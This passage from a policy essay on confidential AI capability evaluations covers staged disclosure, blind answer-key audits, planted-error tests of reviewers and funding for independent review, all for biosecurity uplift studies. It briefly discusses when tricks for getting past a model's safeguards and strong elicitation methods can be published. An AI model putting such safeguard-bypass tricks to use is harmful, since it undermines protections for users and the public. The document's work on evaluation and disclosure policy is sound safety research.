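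David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes how President Clinton ordered the first mass automatic release in 1995, and how later presidents pushed back the deadlines and added exemptions. Relatively few high-level records had come out when David wrote. The Public Interest Declassification Board complains in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that important records of the 9/11 Commission are still classified as their 25-year deadline approaches, although the commission wanted them released. The records include a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received before the attacks.

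People who don't want to wait can ask an agency to review a particular document, and appeal to the panel if the agency refuses. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) reports that the panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 50 years.

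The appeals often succeed. In the 14 decisions, the panel released all or part of 26 of the 33 documents. An older count in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* found that the panel had released more information from 64% of 1,195 documents. These rates suggest that agencies shouldn't have the last word on their own extensions, but they don't mean that most secrets are unjustified, because people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

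Under the order, if the National Declassification Center refers an old record to an agency and gets no decision within a year, the agency loses its claim to keep the information secret. If an agency ignores a request from the public, though, the requester can only appeal and join the queue. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than half of the waiting appeals are there because an agency missed a deadline. New rules from ISOO (2026) let the panel send these cases back to the agency, which then gets another year to decide after missing its first one-year deadline.

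### Software flaws and the 12-month provision

Software researchers use much shorter deadlines. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and promises to publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days. The vendor has time to write a patch but can't keep the flaw secret by doing nothing. The period starts when the flaw is reported, so the vendor also can't delay publication by disputing whether the flaw is real.

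Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators might share specific weaknesses in AI models more widely once the developer has patched them, or after a preset time, "e.g., 12 months". Wider sharing may not include publication, and elsewhere the Forum advises against publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until someone has fixed it. If the developer never fixes it, trusted organizations might learn of it after a year, but the public might never learn of it. The Forum also sets no date for sharing private datasets, threat models or detailed methods, which outsiders would need in order to find most errors.

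All these periods are much longer than a model stays current. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered Opus 4.6, and by April the company already had the more capable Mythos Preview. The next table shows how many later reports Anthropic would publish before each kind of deadline, at its planned rate of one every three to six months.

| Time until release | Later Risk Reports by then |
|---|---|
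| 90 days | None or one |
| 12 months | 2 to 4 |
| 10 years | 20 to 40 |
| 25 years | 50 to 100 |

A 25-year rule would help historians but do almost nothing to correct evaluations. A 12-month rule would usually be too late to change the decision about the tested model, but it could still improve tests that evaluators reuse.

### What a late release can correct

Later readers know what happened after the evaluators reached their verdict. If the evaluators predicted that the next model would stay below a threshold, a reader a year later can check whether it did. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to include predictions of near-term performance in their reports, along with notable disagreements about what the results mean. A developer that considers its predictions too sensitive to publish could seal them, as it would an analysis plan.

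One wrong prediction proves little, but a series can reveal overconfidence. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 predictions, each with 90% confidence, and six are wrong. If the evaluator's confidence was justified and the predictions were independent, six or more would fail only about 1% of the time. Predictions about one model's scores on similar tests tend to fail together, so a fair assessment would need predictions about several models and kinds of test.

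People who read an evaluation after its disclosure can also find bad reasoning behind a verdict that happened to be right. Anyone who read Anthropic's staff survey a year later would notice that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", whether or not the model had turned out to be dangerous. Authors may take more care if they know that strangers will eventually read their work, particularly if they will still be in the same job by then. But they could also leave their doubts out of the file for the same reason, so it is a good idea to require a record of disagreements.

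### Forecasts scored against results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) shows how useful dated predictions can be. In its survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also predicted when AI would gain various abilities and how each would change that risk.

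The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey and before the study came out. The institute concluded that experts were underestimating what current models could do.

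For this test, that is hard to dispute. But the same institute later found an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people about Active Site's laboratory trial before its results were known. They expected too much of novices with AI, and the virologists were furthest off:

| | Completed the core tasks with internet only | Completed them with AI and internet |
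|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts therefore underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. Someone who saw only one of these comparisons would have drawn the wrong general lesson, so an evaluator should record predictions about both kinds of test.

The forecasts of an epidemic are much harder to score. If 2028 passes without one, that would barely favor either estimate, since the chance of no epidemic was 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher one. Changes of opinion are more informative. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

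The starting median of 0.3% is odd, because the experts in the earlier study had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists, and by the second survey it had. The comparison is imperfect, since superforecasters made up a somewhat larger share of the second survey, which also defined the outbreak slightly differently. But it suggests that people may not reliably predict how much a result would alarm them. A developer's statement about what evidence would change its mind should likewise be checked against how it responds when that evidence arrives.

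The institute could make these comparisons because the forecasters had given numbers and dates for measurable outcomes. Readers could not score a confidential report that called a risk "low for the foreseeable future", however early it was released.

### Hazards that don't expire

The strongest argument against a fixed date is that waiting doesn't make dangerous biological information safer to publish. An account of a software flaw is fairly harmless once most users have updated, but a laboratory method for making a pathogen more dangerous will work just as well in 12 months or 25 years, and by then better AI might help more people follow it. Publication is also irreversible, while an evaluator that withholds something for too long can still release it.

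I think this argument holds for the hazardous text but not for most of the file. Executive Order 13526 already makes exceptions for weapons designs. It also tells officials to mark which portions of a document are secret and, where practicable, to put the secret material in a separate addendum if there is only a little of it. An evaluator that did this could keep its laboratory questions secret indefinitely and still release its scores, code, grading statistics and predictions.

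Someone would still need to look at the released parts together. The order allows officials to classify a collection of harmless facts if the collection reveals something that the individual facts don't. Fifty evaluations with every pathogen's name removed might still show which kinds of work the evaluators worry about most.

Model weaknesses fall somewhere between software flaws and laboratory methods. Once a developer retires a model that only it can run, nobody can use a trick for getting past that model's safeguards on it. But the trick might also work on the model's successor, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public. A developer's announcement that it has retired or patched a model is therefore not enough to make publishing the trick safe. Someone first has to test the trick on the models people can still use.

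### Release by date, by event or to a panel

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can delay it by doing nothing | The date may come before the danger has passed | Scores, code, plans and predictions |
| An event, such as a model's retirement or a new safeguard | Release follows the actual danger | The developer may control the event, or it may never happen | Weaknesses in particular models |
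| Access for a restricted panel | Experts can find errors before the decision | The public has to trust the panel | Hazardous questions, answers and transcripts |

Panel review and delayed publication work best together. A panel can read everything at the start, when a correction can still change the decision, and the public can check the panel's statistical work a year later. An event such as a model's retirement can bring the release forward, but it shouldn't replace the fixed date. Otherwise, a developer could delay the release by keeping an old model running for one customer and claiming that it had never retired it.

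The order's rule on silence would suit the harmless parts of an evaluation, such as a table of scores, which a slow reviewer shouldn't be able to hold back. Applying the rule to a laboratory method would be reckless, because the method could become public if a reviewer was away and didn't respond in time.

### A sample clause

A contract between a developer, an evaluator and a custodian might include the following terms. The periods are judgment calls, and a government that commissioned the evaluation could choose others.

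1. *Default.* Twelve months after the evaluator first gives its results to the developer, the custodian publishes the statistical plan, the analysis code, the scores under random question numbers, the reasoning behind the verdict, and all dated predictions and disagreements. It needs nobody's permission.
2. *Hazardous passages.* The custodian removes passages that the panel has marked as hazardous and publishes a short, harmless description of each.
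3. *Panel.* From the first day, a virologist, a statistician and an engineer can read the whole file. None of them works for the developer or the evaluator.
4. *Early release.* The custodian publishes an account of a model weakness sooner if the developer has fixed it and an outside tester confirms that it no longer works on any available model.
5. *Extension.* Anyone who wants to withhold more must apply 90 days before the deadline. The applicant must identify the passage, show how its release would help someone cause harm, explain why removing a few details wouldn't be enough, and propose a new date within 12 months. Embarrassment and the wish to hide a mistake are not valid reasons.
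6. *Silence.* If the panel hasn't ruled by the deadline, the custodian publishes everything except the disputed passage. A substitute panel then has 30 days to rule on the passage, which stays secret until it does.
7. *Errors found.* With the release, the evaluator publishes a list of every known error. For each one, it states the type, who found it and when, the old and new results, and whether the correction changes the verdict. If the list is empty, the evaluator states who looked for errors and for how many hours.
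8. *Preservation.* Nobody may delete any part of the file before its release, and adding new material doesn't restart the clock.

Under term 5, the developer and the evaluator carry the burden of proof because they know the material best and have the most to gain from keeping it secret. The panel may still approve every request if its members fear being blamed for a leak more than being blamed for secrecy, so the yearly count proposed for escrow should include these requests too.

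The error list needs enough detail for a reader to see what each mistake did. In the earlier example, a virologist rechecked a model's answers to 300 questions. Her entry might read:

> An outside virologist found a scoring error in month 7. Graders had rejected 15 correct answers and accepted about 6 wrong ones. Correcting the error raises the score from 62% to about 65%, above the developer's threshold of 64%. The developer added safeguards in month 8.

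## Winning trust and finding errors: the designs compared

A correction like the virologist's makes an evaluation more accurate, but it can reduce public trust in the evaluator, who has just admitted a mistake. A respected panel that endorses a report it couldn't check increases trust without making the report more accurate. The nine designs therefore need comparing both on how many errors they would find and on whether people who can't see the evidence would accept the result.

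### What each purpose requires

A good check catches errors without flagging sound work. The check in the introduction's example caught 80% of serious errors. If it also flagged 10% of sound findings, a third of the findings it flagged would be sound.

A check's legitimacy depends on how good people believe it is. They can't observe its quality directly, so they judge by what they can see, such as whether the reviewers are independent and whether anyone may object. Some of these features, such as independence, also help to find errors because the reviewers aren't checking their own work, but others, such as a famous name, may not.

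### Michael Power and the rituals of verification

The classic worry that checks can reassure people without testing much comes from accounting. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power described how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment after the early 1980s, and called audits "rituals of verification". Auditors often examine an organization's records and controls instead of its work, so an organization can pass by keeping good records. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power credits earlier theories with explaining that organizations adopt practices of doubtful effectiveness because those practices make them look legitimate.

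A confidential AI evaluation could easily become a ritual of this kind. The evaluator's sealed plan, signed log and certified code might all be in order while its answer key is wrong.

But someone has to act on a secret finding before the public can check it. Suppose a government institute finds that a model is dangerous and asks the developer to delay its release by three months. Investors and customers can't see the evidence, so if they don't trust the institute's procedure, they may resist the delay even when the finding is correct. They are more likely to accept it if everyone agreed on the procedure before knowing the result. In an article for The Independent, Power wrote that demanding audits are needed to prevent fraud and waste, but complained that a narrow kind of audit had displaced more public kinds of accountability. Secrecy removes much of that public accountability, so the remaining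 checks have to be better.

A trusted procedure should sometimes produce objections. If 20% of reports contained serious errors and a panel caught 80% of them, it would object to about one report in six and approve 20 in a row only about 3% of the time. A panel that does approve 20 in a row may be reviewing unusually good reports, or it may be missing errors.

### A famous panel and an unknown statistician

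Suppose a panel of Nobel laureates reads a summary of an evaluation, while a statistician nobody has heard of spends a month with the raw data. Neither finds an error. The finding started with a 20% chance of a serious error, and the other numbers are invented too:

| | Famous panel | Unknown statistician |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors the check catches | 10% | 60% |
| Share the public thinks it catches | 80% | 10% |
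| Real chance of an error after a clean result | 18% | 9% |
| Chance the public would estimate | 5% | 18% |

The public would trust the wrong check. Some evidence suggests that credentials are a poor guide to how well reviewers perform. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers for a medical journal with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review*, a later overview, no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted who did well. However, the editors rated the quality of the reviews and didn't count the errors that reviewers found.

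Relevant expertise can still help. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes a randomized trial in which adding a statistician as a reviewer improved how authors reported their work. An evaluator could hire the statistician to do the checking and ask the laureates to confirm that she had full access and could publish her findings.

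### The nine designs against the six errors

The marks below are judgments about each design when it is run well and used alone. "Strong" means the design would probably find most errors of that type, and "partial" means it would find some or would depend on luck.

| Design | Item | Elicitation | Scoring | Analysis | Inference | Selective reporting | Reason from the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
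| Preregistered plan | None | None | None | Partial | Partial | Strong | Readers could compare Active Site's main result with its registered outcome |
| Blind audit of questions | Strong | None | Partial | None | None | None | FutureHouse found papers contradicting about 29% of the answers it checked |
| Escrow | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | There is no public record of anyone using the Paraphrase deposit to check the paper |
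| Secure enclave | None | None | None | Partial | None | Partial | In the 2024 trial, both sides approved the code and shared a log of every action |
| Experts with the unredacted report | None | Partial | None | Partial | Strong | Partial | METR found that Anthropic's survey couldn't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 40% chance |
| Several teams | None | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Krewski's team found missing deaths, but rebuilding the pollution data didn't remove a measurement fault |
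| Code with synthetic data | None | None | None | Strong | None | Partial | The Census Bureau's artificial records were good enough for developing code but lost some real patterns |
| Regulator with full data | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | The FDA judged 51% of antidepressant trials positive, while 94% of published trials looked positive |
| Release on a fixed date | Partial | None | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | Dated forecasts showed that experts had expected AI to match top virologists years too late |

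No design is strong against elicitation errors, because most designs give people only documents or data, not the model. Only the blind audit is strong against wrong answer keys. Adding a vetted reader would considerably improve the enclave's ratings.

The regulator scores best in the table, but no agency yet has this much power over AI developers. Escrow's six partial marks make it look more useful than it has been so far, because all six depend on a competent person applying.

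The designs also differ in what they cost and how easily they could leak:

| Design | Cost | Time | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered plan | A few days of staff time | Days | Very low with a hash |
| Blind audit of questions | About 100 expert hours per 100 questions, plus adjudication | Weeks | Moderate, since outsiders read the questions |
| Escrow | Storage and a committee for as long as the deposit lasts | Months or years, until someone applies | Moderate, since the custodian holds everything |
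| Secure enclave | High at first; one security review took 100 person-days | Minutes to run, much longer to agree on | Low if the hardware and software are sound |
| Experts with the unredacted report | Several specialists for weeks | Nine weeks for METR's one section | Moderate |
| Several teams | High, since each team repeats the work | 22 and 39 months in the two main cases; perhaps weeks with contracts in place | Rises with each team |
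| Code with synthetic data | Low; a French certificate costs €500 to €2,500 | Up to four weeks | Very low |
| Regulator with full data | Very high, since it needs permanent expert staff | Months | Moderate |
| Release on a fixed date | Moderate, since someone has to separate out the hazardous text | 12 months in the sample clause | Low, but nobody can undo a mistaken release |

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives very rough prices for auditing a whole developer. At the lowest of its four levels of assurance, auditors mostly accept the company's statements, and an audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit can't detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. At the next level, which costs $1 million or more, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and can catch a company that reports only its favorable results. The top two levels would cost several million dollars a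 year, and the technology and institutions for them don't exist yet.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The most direct way to measure how well a review catches errors is to plant some and count how many the reviewers find. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* each received three papers, with nine major errors planted in each paper. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, or 29%. Short training courses had little effect, and the averages for the later papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

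If the check in the introduction's example caught 29% of serious errors instead of 80%, a clean result would reduce the chance of a serious error only from 20% to 15%. The reduction may be even smaller, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did.

AI reviewers now do better on some tests of this kind. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together the systems found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. This is a serious weakness for confidential work, where selective reporting and redaction both leave things out. Litvak used an AI judge to match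 the comments to the planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.

He also didn't measure false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and included clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms. The best system found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, and another found 81.1% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

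Reviewers can find many more errors when they have access to the sources. In the astrophysics papers, the one system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which an AI model checked drafts about company accounts. The model caught 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. The test involved one model and a simple task, but it supports giving reviewers the raw records instead of a summary.

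People can also struggle to check automated marking. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted scoring errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if 5% of the ratings in a real evaluation were wrong, about four-fifths of the objections would be mistaken. Someone would have to adjudicate the objections before the evaluator changed any scores.

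An evaluator could test its own reviewers like this:

1. An organizer from outside the team plants 12 errors in the reviewers' copy of the file, two of each type. One might be a swapped answer in the key, and another a deleted run.
2. She publishes a hash of the list, and tells the reviewers that there are planted errors but not how many.
3. After the review, she reveals the list and counts the catches. Other experts judge whether the reviewers' remaining objections are correct.
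4. The evaluator publishes the catch rate for each type of error and the share of objections that were wrong.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker with a similar pair of measurements. It used 90 planted mistakes to estimate how many the checker missed, and human review of 316 flagged issues to find false alarms. Twelve planted errors are too few to judge one review, because if the reviewers catch eight, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 90%. The organizer should therefore pool results from several reviews. She must also keep the altered copy away from anyone calculating the real result.

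### Corrections, disagreements and changed conclusions

Evaluators can also count the corrections they publish. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles about medical trials and found published corrections for 24 (19%). The corrections covered 38 errors, six of them major enough to affect a study's conclusions. An AI evaluator that has issued many reports without correcting any has therefore probably missed some errors.

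Each measure has a weakness, and few schemes report more than one:

| Measure | Main weakness | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | They may be easier or harder to find than real ones | Apparently none of the nine designs' main cases |
| Corrections published | A low count may mean few errors or little searching | Epoch AI lists its corrections to FrontierMath; SecureBio promises errata |
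| Disagreement between reviewers | Competent people can disagree without anyone being wrong | The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, and the organizers of the soccer study |
| Conclusions changed after review | The count depends on how many findings were close to a threshold | METR says whether each issue changed its conclusion; the US declassification panel reports how often it releases what an agency withheld |

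Disagreement between evaluators is especially hard to interpret. NTI warns that differences in method can make findings about the same model look inconsistent. A scheme should publish the reasons evaluators disagree along with how often they do.

### A combined design for an uplift study

Suppose a government commissions a confidential study of 400 novices. Half use the internet and a new AI model, and the rest use only the internet. Everyone answers 20 hazardous questions. The developer must add stronger safeguards unless the 95% confidence interval rules out a gain of 10 percentage points.

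The true gain is 12 points, but the study has four faults:

- Three of the 20 answers in the key are wrong.
- A token limit cuts off the model's answers to a fifth of the questions, which makes them useless.
- The graders reject a valid method that the AI group uses more often, which hides 1.5 points of the gain.
- A coding slip hides another 2.5 points.

If the cut-off answers are spread evenly and both groups match the wrong keys equally often, the reported gain is 12 × 0.8 × 0.85 − 1.5 − 2.5, or about 4.2 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval extends about 4 points on each side. Its upper end is 8.2, so the developer adds nothing.

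The next table adds the checks one at a time. The last column gives the gain the study would report if the checks stopped at that row, with the upper end of the interval in brackets.

| Step | What it catches | What still gets through | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside statistician reviews the plan, and the evaluator publishes its hash | Selective reporting and a badly chosen test | Faults in the questions, model and marking | 4.2 (8.2) |
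| Two outside virologists audit the answer key blind | Item errors | Mistakes that both virologists share | 5.6 (9.6) |
| An independent tester tries to improve the model's performance, with and without its refusals | Elicitation errors | Techniques the tester doesn't know | 8.0 (12.0) |
| An outside expert marks a random sample again without knowing the groups | Scoring errors | Rare errors outside the sample | 9.5 (13.5) |
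| Two statisticians analyze the raw records separately | Analysis errors | Faults in how the evaluator collected the records | 12.0 (16.0) |
| A panel reads the full argument and questions the staff | Inference errors | Assumptions about attackers that the whole panel shares | 12.0 (16.0) |
| A custodian keeps the file and releases the harmless parts after 12 months | Remaining errors in the statistics, reasoning and predictions | Errors in text that stays secret | Corrected if necessary |

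The verdict changes when the tester discovers the token limit. The audit and the tester's work have to come before the participants start, because an evaluator can re-mark old answers with a corrected key but can't give 200 people a better model after they have finished.

The sealed plan and the panel guard against omissions and overclaims in the report. The statistician can ask for any outcome missing from the draft. If the draft claims that experts would also gain little, the panel can object that the study tested only novices. None of these steps can establish whether the gain would carry over to a laboratory.

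The table assumes that each check works. If each of the four faults instead had an independent 80% chance of being found, the study would find all four only 41% of the time, but it would still reach the right verdict about 99% of the time, because fixing any two faults is enough. If each check caught its fault only 29% of the time, like the *BMJ* reviewers, the study would reach the right verdict about 54% of the time. These figures ignore chance variation between participants. They show why it is worth testing the checks, by planting errors in the marking and the data, before relying on a design that looks thorough on paper.

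### Who pays, who chooses and who may dissent

A reviewer's fee shouldn't depend on her verdict, but that rule alone doesn't make her independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor may still worry about losing future work or access. In other industries, a firm that gets more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees from one client may count as too dependent on it. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, an auditor that works only for them could exceed those limits. With five equal clients, it would get 20% of its fees from each.

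Developers could instead pay into a common fund that hires the reviewers. The Health Effects Institute has a similar arrangement, with money from both the regulator and the industry it regulates. The fund would need a board that developers don't control, or they could cut its funding after a few critical reviews.

The fund should also choose the reviewers. It could set a minimum catch rate on planted errors and pick at random from everyone who meets it and has no conflict of interest. This would give the unknown statistician a fair chance against the famous panel. It would also reward reviewers for finding mistakes, whereas a developer that chooses its own reviewers may prefer those who find fewer.

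Every reviewer should be free to publish a dissent, with only hazardous details removed. A panel that has to agree on one text tends to leave out an objection that only the engineer understood. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and publish a reply, but not to delay or reword the dissent. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends arbitration for disputes about redactions, and says auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. SecureBio publishes its own reports beside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

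Someone at the developer also has to answer the criticism. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on whether they named a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score was 0%.

### How much secrecy better models justify

There is a good case for more secrecy as models improve. A vague description of a laboratory method may be harmless today because only an expert could fill in the gaps, but next year's model might fill them in for anyone. Testing better models also requires harder and more dangerous questions.

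However, evaluation mistakes also become more dangerous as models improve. If a wrong answer key could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, more experts should check the key, even if fewer people are allowed to see it. The greater danger justifies tighter room security and stricter vetting of readers, but someone other than the evaluator should still check the work.

The view that evaluators could safely publish most of their methods is also largely right. SecureBio's policy is to disclose its testing frameworks, tools and settings, and Active Site published its statistical plan and code. Evaluators should by default publish details such as sample sizes, rules for handling dropouts and programs that calculate averages, because these won't become dangerous as models improve.

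The two views conflict most over elicitation. A prompt or set of tools that greatly raises a model's score could also help an attacker, but outsiders who can't see it can't tell whether the evaluators tried hard enough. The evaluators could publish the hours spent, the token budgets and the score at each budget, and show the prompt or tools only to testers from other organizations. If those testers get a higher score with their own methods, the evaluators can publish the new score without revealing how the testers got it.
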